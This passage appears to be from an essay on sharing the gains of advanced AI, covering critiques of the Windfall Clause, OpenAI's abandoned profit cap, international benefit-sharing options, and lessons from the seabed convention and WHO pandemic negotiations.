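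Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, made the main objection in 2020, in a critique posted as *jan leike on the windfall clause*. Someone has to write the clause today on a small budget, and it must later bind a company that has become far richer and may have different managers. He imagines $10 million spent to protect a $10 trillion windfall, a ratio of one to a million, and doubts that any legal system has faced such a mismatch. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in the 1990s, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

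Leike says his numbers are made up, and they overstate a company's incentive to escape the obligation. Under the proposed brackets, a company with $11 trillion in profit and world output of $268 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend $10 trillion escaping the obligation. One reply to his critique is that extra lawyers eventually stop helping, because the result depends on the judge and the evidence. Both points weaken his argument, but a company that owed $1.7 trillion would still have reason to search very thoroughly for loopholes.

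No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest example was OpenAI's 2019 announcement that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that anything above this limit would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI abandoned the limit in its 2025 restructuring and gave investors ordinary shares, while the non-profit received about a quarter of the company. Sam Altman said that the old structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Even if he was right about the competition, the episode shows that a company can rewrite a promise about enormous profits before earning them.

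Some contracts would be harder for a company to escape. The contract could require the company to pay the legal costs of anyone who successfully enforced it. The company could also give shares to an independent trust now, so that the trust would already own them and would not have to sue for them later. Giving the shares now would cost current shareholders more, so fewer companies would probably agree to it.

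O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes may be better overall. They prefer to start with a voluntary clause because it requires only the company's consent and could pay people in other countries. Sharing might also reduce the pressure to win by any means, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses the clause as a way to make competition between AI companies safer. But a company that kept 80% or more of a multitrillion-dollar prize would still have a strong reason to race for it.

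### Sharing AI's benefits between countries

Governments could also promise a share of AI's benefits to countries with no leading AI company. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. These options give the recipient very different amounts of control.

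| What a country receives | What it can do | How easily the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data or training for engineers | Build some systems of its own | Hard, once it has delivered them |
| Access to another country's systems | Use them in hospitals, schools and businesses | Easy, by cutting off the service |
| Money | Spend it on whatever it needs most | Future payments can stop |

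Supporters have different motives. Some want faster growth in poor countries, and for them access or money may be enough. Others want countries to direct their own technology, which requires chips and skills. A programme that satisfies the first group can disappoint the second, because a country could have excellent AI doctors but no influence over the company that supplies them. Leading states may want allies, export markets or support for their own rules.

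Sharing may also bring states into safety agreements. A leading state could offer advanced systems to any country that lets inspectors into its data centres and obeys common limits. This is a better basis for a lasting bargain than charity, since each side gives the other something it wants. The GovAI report adds that sharing could make losing an AI race less harmful, and so reduce the pressure to race dangerously.

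The power to withdraw access would help enforce such an agreement, but the leading state could also use it to demand support in an unrelated trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among their main concerns. Supplying chips instead would give the recipient more independence, but would also make it easier to build dangerous systems that nobody could switch off from abroad.

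Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" can leave poorer countries dependent. They argue that earlier benefit-sharing schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power, and that sharing the benefits of AI is becoming part of the contest between the United States and China. They propose that poorer countries use the leverage they have. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, so it might be able to demand the means to develop its own systems as well as access to American ones.

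Much sharing may happen without any agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of the GovAI report, notes that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models and that prices for advanced systems are falling quickly. Markets can spread useful software this way, but they do not give a foreign user a share of the profits or a vote.

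### The seabed and the pandemic treaty

Governments have tried before to agree in advance on how rich and poor countries would share uncertain gains, in this case from metals on the deep ocean floor. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared these metals the "common heritage of mankind" and created an international authority to license mining. Each applicant had to offer two sites, one of which the authority could keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and could require miners to share their technology on commercial terms.

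The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany also declined to sign it. In 1994, before commercial mining had begun, a second agreement rewrote the terms. It removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, ended the members' duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Britain and Germany then joined, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty.

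The authority, the reserved sites and the principle of sharing all survived. The terms that failed put heavy burdens on countries that could mine without them. Uncertainty had not worked as a veil of ignorance, because everyone in 1982 knew who had the technology, even though nobody knew how much the metals were worth.

In a more recent attempt, after the COVID-19 pandemic, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. They postponed the hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, gives the figures in the agreement's Article 12. In a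 pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production, with at least 10% of production donated and the rest of the 20% offered at affordable prices.

Agreement on these numbers has not settled the dispute. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that in December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts under which anyone given access to pathogens would take on enforceable duties from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that strict duties at the research stage could slow science, burden small companies and drive users out of the system. African countries want each state to keep control of its samples and raw data, while the EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules.

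Governments missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the eighth round in September demanded binding contracts with manufacturers. In November, Indonesia said on behalf of a group of mostly developing countries that they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*). The ninth round ended on November 13 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports significant progress and plans for three more rounds before the next deadline, in May 2027.

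As with the seabed, countries are uncertain about only part of what matters. None of them knows where the next pandemic will start, so they all have a reason to want a system. But they know which countries have large drug companies, and therefore who will probably have vaccines to share. Some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Negotiating carefully may produce better terms, but a new pandemic could remove the uncertainty before the delegations finish.

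Countries that provide pathogens have something to withhold. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, complaining that its people could not afford vaccines made from them. In 2011 WHO members adopted a system for pandemic influenza under which manufacturers sign supply contracts in advance. This suggests that poorer countries get firmer promises when richer ones need their cooperation. An African country with no chips and little training data that AI companies still need would be in a weaker position.

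Both negotiations also show why a broad majority is not enough. In 1982 most countries accepted terms that the likely miners could refuse, and the majority later made concessions to bring them in. The pandemic negotiators are trying to make manufacturers' signatures part of the system. An AI agreement would need the consent of the companies that earn the profits, or of governments able and willing to compel them.

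### Who may bind whom

Forethought's basic case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. But it is hard to avoid hurting others if the United States and China divide resources that nobody owns yet. A Kenyan would keep everything she now holds but lose her chance to claim a share. Kenya also has almost no chance of winning the AI race, so it has nothing to trade for a share. The seabed convention dealt with this problem by treating the resource as common property before anyone could mine it, and an AI agreement could similarly reserve part of the gains for countries outside the deal. In Forethought's example, the two powers would have enough to do this easily.

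People can be represented in a negotiation without consenting to its result. Rebel News complains that Canada's cabinet could ratify the Pandemic Agreement without a vote in Parliament, although the government would normally put any signed treaty before the House for at least 21 sitting days. If an agreement divided power over AI permanently, a vote in each country would be worth holding, because it would give better evidence that the people there accepted the terms.

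Later generations cannot vote on an agreement made now. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. If every AI agreement expired that soon, a power that expected to be ahead in 20 years could wait for the terms to lapse. But permanent terms would let people who know very little about advanced AI decide for everyone after them. A sensible compromise would be to make the limits on domination last and leave most of the resources undivided. Our descendants could then use those resources in ways we have not thought of, and neither power could take them all in the meantime.

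Later governments can often undo what earlier ones promised. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, outside the system that the 1994 agreement had revised to attract the United States. His government also says the United States left the WHO in January 2026. This freedom to reverse course has value because voters are entitled to change their minds about policy. But it also gives other countries a good reason to ask for part of their share immediately, in money, chips or stock, before they give up anything they could not get back.
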